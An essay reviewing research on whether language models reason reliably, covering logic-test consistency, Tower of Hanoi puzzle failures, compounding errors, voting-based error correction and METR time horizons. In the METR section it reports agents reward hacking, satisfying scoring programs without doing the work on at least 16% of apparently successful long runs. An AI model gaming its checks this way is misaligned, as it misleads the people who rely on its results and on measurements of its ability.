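Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to design a test that makes this distinction. In their main task, the prompt describes a line of people with one sentence about each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order. It then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The rule is always that if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. Only the number of people changes, doubling from 4 up to 1,024.

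Each problem also comes in a second wording, which turns some of the sentences round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles everything again. The correct answer stays the same. Let C₀ be 1 if the model is right on the original wording and 0 if it is wrong, and let C₁ be the same for the second wording. A model meets the competence condition only if

C₀ = C₁ = 1

for every problem at every size. Jiang and Zhai treat this as a necessary condition, so a single failure violates it, while success on a finite number of problems can't prove that the model would succeed on the rest.

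They gave each model 200 pairs of prompts at each size and measured the proportion of pairs with both answers right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U). Average accuracy equals R + U/2. On problems with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 77.5% of the original prompts and 68.5% of the reworded ones. Those accuracies are compatible with any R from 46% to 68.5%. The measured R was 56.8%, while U was 32.7% and D was 10.5%. If success on the two wordings were independent, R would be about 53%, so getting a problem right in one wording was only weak evidence that the model would get it right in the other. With four people, R was 97%.

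Some of this disagreement could be chance, since these models can give different answers to the same prompt. To check this, Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompts twice. Across all sizes, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when the prompts were identical and 87.9% of the time when the wording differed. Shuffling the sentences made little difference, but turning all of them round lowered its accuracy by about nine points more.

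Wording affected accuracy even when the line of people was the same. When "in front of" and "behind" became "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording, averaged over all sizes, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B did well with the invented comparison "more zorbic than" but scored close to chance on reworded problems with the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", even though the prompt explained that they were opposites. One possible reason is that "more" and "less" are familiar opposites whatever word follows them. This is the sort of result to expect from a system that relies on familiar wording.

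But in all these runs the models had to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-4.1 could use no more than 20 tokens, a severe limit for a problem with 1,023 sentences. Jiang and Zhai removed this limit for another model, GPT-5.4, by giving it the same prompts at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original wording before the slash and for the second wording after it.

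| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people | 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 / 82.6 | 67.0 / 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 / 96.9 | 64.5 / 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 / 98.8 | 85.0 / 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 / 99.4 | 94.0 / 65.0 |

With written steps, GPT-5.4 again succeeded almost every time on lists of up to 1,024 people. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from its results without written steps that it couldn't apply the rule to long lists. GPT-4.1 is a different model, but this finding makes its 56.8% much weaker evidence of a missing ability.

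Qwen3.5-27B's results show how much a limit on reasoning length can affect a score. With up to 24,000 tokens for its reasoning, the model solved 100% of the original problems and 99.6% of the reworded ones, counting only those it finished. Counting the unfinished ones as wrong lowers the figures to 87.0% and 79.1%. The first pair of figures is the better measure of whether the model can apply the rule, while the second is more useful to someone who needs an answer to every question.

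The results for 2,048 people are harder to interpret because these problems differed from the smaller ones in wording as well as length. At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrote about 15,000 tokens per original problem but was right on both wordings only about 63% of the time, a figure calculated from its accuracy and its rate of agreement. None of the answers was cut off, so lack of room doesn't explain the drop. On the smaller problems, the reversed sentences all concerned one end of the line, whereas at 2,048 they were scattered along it. Scattering them on the smaller problems lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the second wording from 82.6% to 74.9% when it wrote no steps. Jiang and Zhai therefore don't attribute the drop to length alone. Testing the model at high effort on 1,024 people, with the reversed sentences scattered, would help separate the two explanations.

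### A condition that people would not meet

Jiang and Zhai tested no people, but nobody would meet their condition. A person given 1,023 shuffled sentences and no paper would quickly lose track. With paper and a few hours, she might get most problems right, but the condition requires all of them. There are 3,600 questions in total, from nine sizes between 4 and 1,024, with 200 problems per size and two wordings per problem. Someone with a 99.9% chance of getting each question right would have only about a 3% chance of getting them all right. GPT-5.4 fails too, even at high effort and on problems with no more than 1,024 people, because it got at least one wording wrong in roughly a dozen of the 1,800 pairs.

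In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. If someone concluded from GPT-5.4's failure to meet this condition that it lacks a competence people have, that would be anthropofabulation. Jiang and Zhai do not draw that conclusion, but they cite Chomsky as the source of their distinction, and he meant competence to be something a person can have despite slips and limited memory. A condition that a single slip violates measures performance, however many problems it covers. If meeting it were necessary for competence, no one would be competent at addition, since anyone who adds enough long columns of figures will eventually get one wrong.

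Allowing some errors would make the condition more reasonable, but then someone has to decide how many. Jiang and Zhai considered finding the size at which agreement between the two wordings falls below 85%. When they simulated repeating the experiment, an earlier version of the test reproduced GPT-5's crossing point only about half the time, because the model's results stayed close to the threshold. They prefer to report the whole pattern of right and wrong answers across sizes and wordings, which is more useful than a verdict. A model that does well on short lists in any wording, gets worse as they grow and recovers when it can write out its steps looks like a system that has the rule and makes mistakes. A model that fails with four people whenever "behind" replaces "in front of" probably doesn't have the rule in a general form.

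Passing the test can also mislead. An earlier version accidentally listed the names at the top of the prompt in the order the people stood. A small model trained on such prompts was right at least 99% of the time in both wordings, with as many as 2,048 people, which is very close to meeting the condition. When the researchers shuffled the list, its accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%, so it had mostly been reading the order off the list instead of applying the rule to the sentences.

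Even the corrected task has a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each appears in only one sentence. If Amy's sentence puts her in front of someone, she is first in line, and the other 1,022 sentences don't matter. A wrong answer might mean that the model failed to find one sentence in a long text, so it doesn't show how many steps of inference the model can manage.

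Jiang and Zhai stress that a failure in their test does not reveal its internal cause. The model may have misread the sentences, or read them correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. They also examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. On problems with up to 32 people, it answered "yes" to more than nine questions in ten and was right only slightly more often than chance. Yet a simple classifier could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity with high accuracy. One explanation is that the network had the information but a bias towards "yes" overrode it, though Jiang and Zhai caution that this does not rule out errors at an earlier stage.

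## Failures on long puzzles and how small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was part of a larger study that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025 and later revised to answer critics. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Reasoning models had scored lower on the 2025 round of a well-known American school competition than on the 2024 round, although human contestants scored higher in 2025, so the models may have seen the 2024 problems during training. Puzzles give a tester more control, because the tester can make them larger without changing the rules and use a program to check every move.

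### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The study used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and must swap places by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

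| Puzzle | What grows | Moves needed | Where accuracy was near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | From about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | N checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | From about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | N pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | From about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | N blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

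The exact sizes varied from model to model. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program replayed the moves and failed the answer if any move was illegal or the last position was not the goal. A Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest, but a list with 254 legal moves and one illegal move scored zero.

The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a reasoning trace and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary counterpart of R1. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On middle-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large puzzles, every model scored about zero.

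The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they became shorter, most clearly in o3-mini, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' reasoning effort does not scale with difficulty.

They found that putting an algorithm in the prompt does not help with either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, but the evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because its pseudocode doesn't determine which checker to move. It tries every move in turn and backs up after a dead end, so a model following it still has to search. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, but it requires the model to remember a stack of half-finished subtasks.

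Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list the 31 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made its first mistake as early as the fourth crossing. If only the number of moves mattered, River Crossing should have been easier. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had learned less about larger River Crossing puzzles because the web contains few examples of them. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi requires almost no decision at each move, while a puzzle like Blocks World requires a search. Both explanations may be partly right. In either case, the number of moves can predict results only within one kind of puzzle.

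### Output limits

Lawsen argued in a reply, also from June 2025, that the study had measured how much text the models could write. At ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Any model had to fail on puzzles with more than 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those from their revision.

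But accuracy had already collapsed at about eight disks, where the list takes only roughly 2,550 tokens. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted that the longest lists were too long for some models but argued that this could not explain the failures with eight disks. Lawsen's reply concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

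If a model chose to stop early, its answer should be a short list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 or 50 moves, which looks like a mistake rather than a decision to stop. They also discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which should have removed most outright refusals.

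Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models write that an answer would be too long to give in full. They asked six reasoning models for complete lists of moves, with 30 problems at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, and used other language models to search the traces for such statements. They call this behavior "context anxiety", but their findings don't depend on whether the models feel anything. They attribute 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to context anxiety, but only 11% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

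These figures give Lawsen's explanation some support for two of the models in the Apple study, but they are rough. The judging models were told to count statements about length, not to check whether the tested model then gave up. Compared with human readers, the judges wrongly flagged about a fifth of the traces that contained no such statement and missed about a fifth of those that did.

A training experiment in the same paper suggests that complaints about length cause fewer failures than they appear to. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful traces that contained no such complaints. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing. With seven disks, the rate of detected complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but correct solutions rose only from one in 30 to two in 30, so most of that model's failures must have had another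 cause.

### The boat and the program

The River Crossing test had a more basic fault. All its larger puzzles used a boat that held three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across. Lawsen noticed this and objected that models were losing marks for recognizing an impossible puzzle, though the reply quotes no output in which a model does so. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for two is therefore enough for up to three pairs, and a boat for three is enough for up to five.

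Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs from their revision. They wrote that puzzles of that size need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem, but they did not call these cases unsolvable. They also wrote that their finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs.

That defence holds for the models they tested but not for all models of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles and ran each one ten times. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Its worst results therefore came on a puzzle of middling size, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which reasoning fails beyond a certain size.

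Lawsen's other test, in which models wrote a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, led to a dispute about the purpose of the original test. Marcus regarded the success with code as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic programs, because the networks could not solve the puzzle reliably by themselves. Shojaee and colleagues compare the request for a program to a student's complaint that software can do the integrals in a mathematics exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The program does show that ignorance of the procedure did not cause the models' failures, though the models may simply have recalled it.

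The reply also has defects. Lawsen states that Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, did most of the writing. The reply gives no accuracy figures for the test with the program. An earlier version assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. This put the limit at about seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed, so it seemed to explain the result. Commenters pointed out that models do not do this, so the explanation failed. The earlier version also gave a figure of five tokens per move, but its formulas used ten. The list of references still gives the Apple paper the identifier of a paper about DeepSeek-R1. These defects do not affect the objection about the boat, which is correct.

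### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose that a model gets each move wrong with probability e, that a mistake at one move does not affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that the model never repairs one. It gets two moves in a row right with probability (1 − e)², and n moves in a row with probability

P(no error in n moves) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. If a model has a 0.1% chance of error on every move, regardless of the number of disks, its chance of a perfect solution is about 88% with 7 disks, 77% with 8, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12.

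Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring 0.96 gives 0.92, which is a small loss, but squaring 0.6 gives 0.36. As disks are added, accuracy therefore stays high for a while and then drops steeply, even though nothing changes in the model at that point. Halving the error rate allows about twice as many moves for the same chance of success, which means only one more disk.

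The formula counts against a common interpretation of such graphs. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts stated all the rules, and a program checked the answers. They hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. Accuracy declined abruptly: in the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the two easiest levels, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed at the fourth.

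Yet Utsho and colleagues give the formula for compounding errors in their description of the puzzle, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A system that applies the right procedure with rare slips would produce the same steep curve, so the steepness is not evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Their results across puzzles are more informative. GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi but solved every level up to the sixth in Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of a set of conditions. Utsho and colleagues interpret this unevenness as a lack of general reasoning. But finding such values can take a lot of searching, while the answer is short. A model that can find them but cannot list the moves of a textbook puzzle may have more trouble with long answers than with hard problems.

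### Estimating the error per move

The results in *Lost in Context* make it possible to try the formula on real models. If a model solves a share A of the puzzles that take n moves, the error per move that would produce this result is

e = 1 − A^(1/n)

The table applies this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using accuracies reported by Igbinedion and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those accuracies and do not appear in the paper. The final column shows the accuracy that a constant error rate of 0.15% per move would give.

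| Disks | Moves | Reported accuracy | Implied error per move | Accuracy at a constant 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 0.06% | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 0.16% | 83% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 0.23% | 68% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 0.18% | 22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0.10% | 0.2% |

The number of moves grows 65-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the implied error rate per move stays between about 0.06% and 0.23%. The same calculation gives 0.08% to 0.19% for OpenAI's o4-mini over these sizes and 0.34% to 0.59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 6 to 10 disks. The fall from 96% to 16% between 6 and 10 disks can therefore be explained without a loss of ability, since a model that makes one or two mistakes in a thousand moves would do about as badly.

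Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, or about 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, yet they capped these models at 64,000. If that estimate is right, no complete answer would have fit, so the 2% in the last row is hard to explain and the row deserves little weight. The cap for o4-mini was high enough, at 128,000 tokens for an answer that needed about 53,000. Several of the published accuracies are also impossible with 30 problems. One success in 30 is 3.3%, so a score of 2% must come from a different number of trials or from some averaging that the paper does not describe. If each accuracy rests on about 30 problems, chance alone could move a figure like 55% by nine percentage points or more in either direction.

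Even so, the implied error is not quite constant. In all six models it rises from 6 disks to 8, then falls at 10. The rise suggests that individual moves get harder as the puzzle grows, perhaps because the model must track more disks or read back more text. The later fall may come from differences between attempts. If the model happens to use a reliable way of writing out the moves in only some attempts, those attempts will account for most of the few successes on the longest puzzles, which makes the average error look smaller than it is.

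A roughly constant error rate also leaves open what kind of process is making the errors. Someone copying a thousand moves from a book will make occasional mistakes, as will someone working out each move, and the same formula applies to both. A success rate also doesn't show where the failures happened. If 45% of attempts with eight disks ended in a refusal and the rest were perfect, there would be no wrong moves, but accuracy would still be 55%, as in the table.

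### Where the first mistake falls

The position of the first mistake is better evidence, because the formula makes a prediction about it. If the error rate is constant, a model should be as likely to go wrong at move 20 of a large puzzle as at move 20 of a small one.

The results of Shojaee and colleagues do not fit a constant error rate well. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake within about 50 moves, which corresponds to an error rate between 1% and 2% per move. At that rate it should have solved the five-disk puzzle only 53% to 73% of the time, but its accuracy there was almost perfect. So the model did worse on the early moves of a large puzzle than on the moves of a small one. They also report that the model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had completed more than 100 moves with 10. A few such reversals prove little, because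 single attempts would vary about that much by chance under a constant error rate, but the five-disk result is harder to explain by chance.

One explanation is that the model has practically memorized the short solutions but has to work out the long ones. Another is that it spends less effort on each move in a long puzzle, which would fit the shorter traces. Either way, the error rate per step changes with the size of the puzzle, so a single rate describes the model only roughly.

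Shojaee and colleagues offer a different argument against compounding errors as the explanation. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 failed with eight disks at temperature zero, whereas at the usual setting it solved 18% of its eight-disk attempts and failed with nine. They conclude that random choice of tokens is not the main cause of the collapse.

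That conclusion seems right, but it does not rule out compounding errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong, and a mistake spoils the solution whether or not chance produced it. The 25 attempts also provide little more evidence than one would, because the study has only one eight-disk puzzle and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time.

River Crossing shows that the error rate can depend heavily on the kind of step. With a boat that holds four, one pair can act as the crew, take another pair across and come back for the next. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. In tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs but failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The crossings repeat a single pattern, so each is easy to derive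 from the one before, whereas the correct move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the positions of all the disks.

### Dividing the puzzle into stages

To test whether long answers cause the failures, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer came near the output limit. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. They conclude that the output limit cannot be the whole explanation.

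This is good evidence against Lawsen's main argument. It is weaker evidence against the compounding-error explanation, because all 255 moves still have to be right and nothing in the procedure catches a wrong one. Asking for the moves in stages may make some of them harder. A model given only a position from the middle of the puzzle has to infer which part of the procedure it is in, whereas its earlier text would show this if it were writing the whole list.

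In another version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. They did worse and began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions. The formula for compounding errors does not describe this failure. The models followed the rules for a long time but did not identify, or lost track of, which legal move led towards the solution. A person who knew the rules but not the procedure might fail in a similar way.

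### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have even a 50% chance of finishing, a system would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small language models that are not reasoning models.

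MAKER uses a separate call to a model for every move. The prompt contains only what the model needs for that move, and the answer gives the move and the information for the next call, so earlier moves do not accumulate in the context. But any of the million calls can still go wrong, so the system also has to correct errors.

It does this by voting. The program asks for the same move several times and counts the answers until one of them is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that the answers are independent, and that all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

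P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, one answer in 100 is wrong. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in 10,000, a lead of three to about one in a million, and a lead of four to about one in 100 million. Over 1,048,575 moves, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Because the answers nearly always agree, a lead of four requires only slightly more than four answers per move on average.

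Voting works only because the steps are so small. When the program votes on single moves, the right answer is by far the most common one. If a model with the same 1% error rate wrote out complete solutions for ten disks and the program voted on those, a perfect list of 1,023 moves would appear about once in 29,000 attempts, so the votes would go to lists with mistakes.

Meyerson and colleagues add a filter for suspicious answers. MAKER discards an answer in the wrong format and asks again, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes too. Developers usually try to repair such an answer or extract the useful part. The filter is mainly meant to catch mistakes that several answers share. If some position led the model to prefer the same wrong move every time, p would be below 50% there, and more votes would only make that move more likely to win.

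Because of that condition, the result is evidence about the model as well as the method. If the model had lacked the right rule for some type of position, the wrong move would probably have won the vote there, and the solution would have failed. This never happened across a million positions, so the model's mistakes on single moves must have been mostly scattered slips. We would expect this on the second reading of the opening case, that models reason imperfectly.

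The experiment supports the narrow claim that the model can usually make one correct move when a prompt gives it what it needs. It does not show that the model could have solved the puzzle by itself, because people decided what counted as a step, and a program issued the calls, passed on the position and counted the votes. Small models without reasoning traces were good enough, which suggests that each move takes very little reasoning, as Raju and Netrapalli argued. Meyerson and colleagues describe their subject as execution and leave the question of whether models really reason to philosophers.

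Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even when it worked in stages, and the contrast with MAKER probably has several causes. MAKER used the smallest possible stages and checked each one by voting, while Gemini's stages had no check. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task into steps, and they call it an open question how a system could find a good division automatically. The division is obvious for the Tower of Hanoi, where each move is a step and two answers agree if they name the same move. Most long tasks have no such obvious division, and working out the steps is often the hardest part.

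## Long software tasks

Long software tasks differ from the Tower of Hanoi in that nobody gives the programmer a list of steps, a mistake can stay hidden for weeks, and there is usually time to repair it. Developers now give such work to agents, which are language models that work through a scaffold for many turns without a person. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

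### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes each task as having written instructions (such as "train this classifier"), a field for the solution, and a program that scores the solution.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates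 or the times of the people who checked the task.

The agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. The best model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also tested in the Apple puzzle study. It had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

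METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. The tasks cover a narrow range of work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people METR timed had no background on each task, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

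METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its newer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and its GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of about three and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon on the older tasks had been 2 hours and 17 minutes, so changing the tasks can change a horizon by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

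Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they fail half the time, was about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours), and their 80% horizon was about an hour and a half (interval 50 minutes to 2 hours and 40 minutes). In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails.

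Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR ignores failed human attempts, and finds that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time is steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

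In November 2026, METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that its staff considered useful.

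### The half-life of an agent

It isn't obvious why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should fail at a sixteen-hour one, which might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose that for every minute of work, as measured by human time, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

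P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task of length h has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. This is the same formula as for compounding errors on the disk puzzle, with minutes in place of moves. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

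If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% ones, and in the figures for early 2026 the fraction is an eighth.

Ord also noticed that people don't fit the constant-rate pattern. On METR's tasks, they succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord put the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but that halves the success rate once for every doubling of length. A constant rate would halve it every hour and a half, or eight times in 12 hours, giving a success rate of about 0.4%. The gap between people and the prediction is therefore larger than Ord says. People may be better at repairing their mistakes,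 though the human curve also mixes individuals of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the agent gets further into the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, most of them around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He compares agents to large, long-lived mammals, which have so many cells that they would be expected to die of cancer early. They probably survive because they evolved better ways of correcting errors.

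In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about ten minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of up to about 37 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

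### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

A failure rate may fall over time because the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Ord mentioned this second explanation in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) worked it out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

Suppose at every task length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The failure rate is constant within each task.

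| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | A single constant rate would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 12% |

By two hours, the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. The averages alone therefore make the agent seem less likely to fail as it works. Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precise the measurements are.

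Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether the failure rate is constant. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is 47%, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. The two chances are equal for any mixture of constant rates, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length. Given such a mixture, if two attempts at a task both succeed more often than one attempt at a task twice as long, the failure rate cannot be constant or falling.

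Repeated attempts at METR's tasks agree more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which all four of four attempts succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant rate, it would be four times shorter. Zhao's own estimates from the older data count against a constant or falling rate for each of five leading models, while the result in the newer data depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

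Zhao cautions that the calculation assumes a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour, and METR never gives agents the same task at two lengths. Attempts at the same task would also agree if human time were a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because some two-hour tasks might then be trivial for it and others too hard.

### Slips and gaps

That last possibility matters for deciding whether an agent lacks an ability or uses it unreliably. An agent with a two-hour horizon might have an even chance on every two-hour task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. The curve would be the same in both cases, but the first agent's failures would be slips, while the second's would come from gaps in its abilities.

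According to METR, whether an agent succeeds depends partly on the task and partly on chance. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Zhao, citing work by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that across METR's data, all attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% under a simple model that treats attempts as independent.

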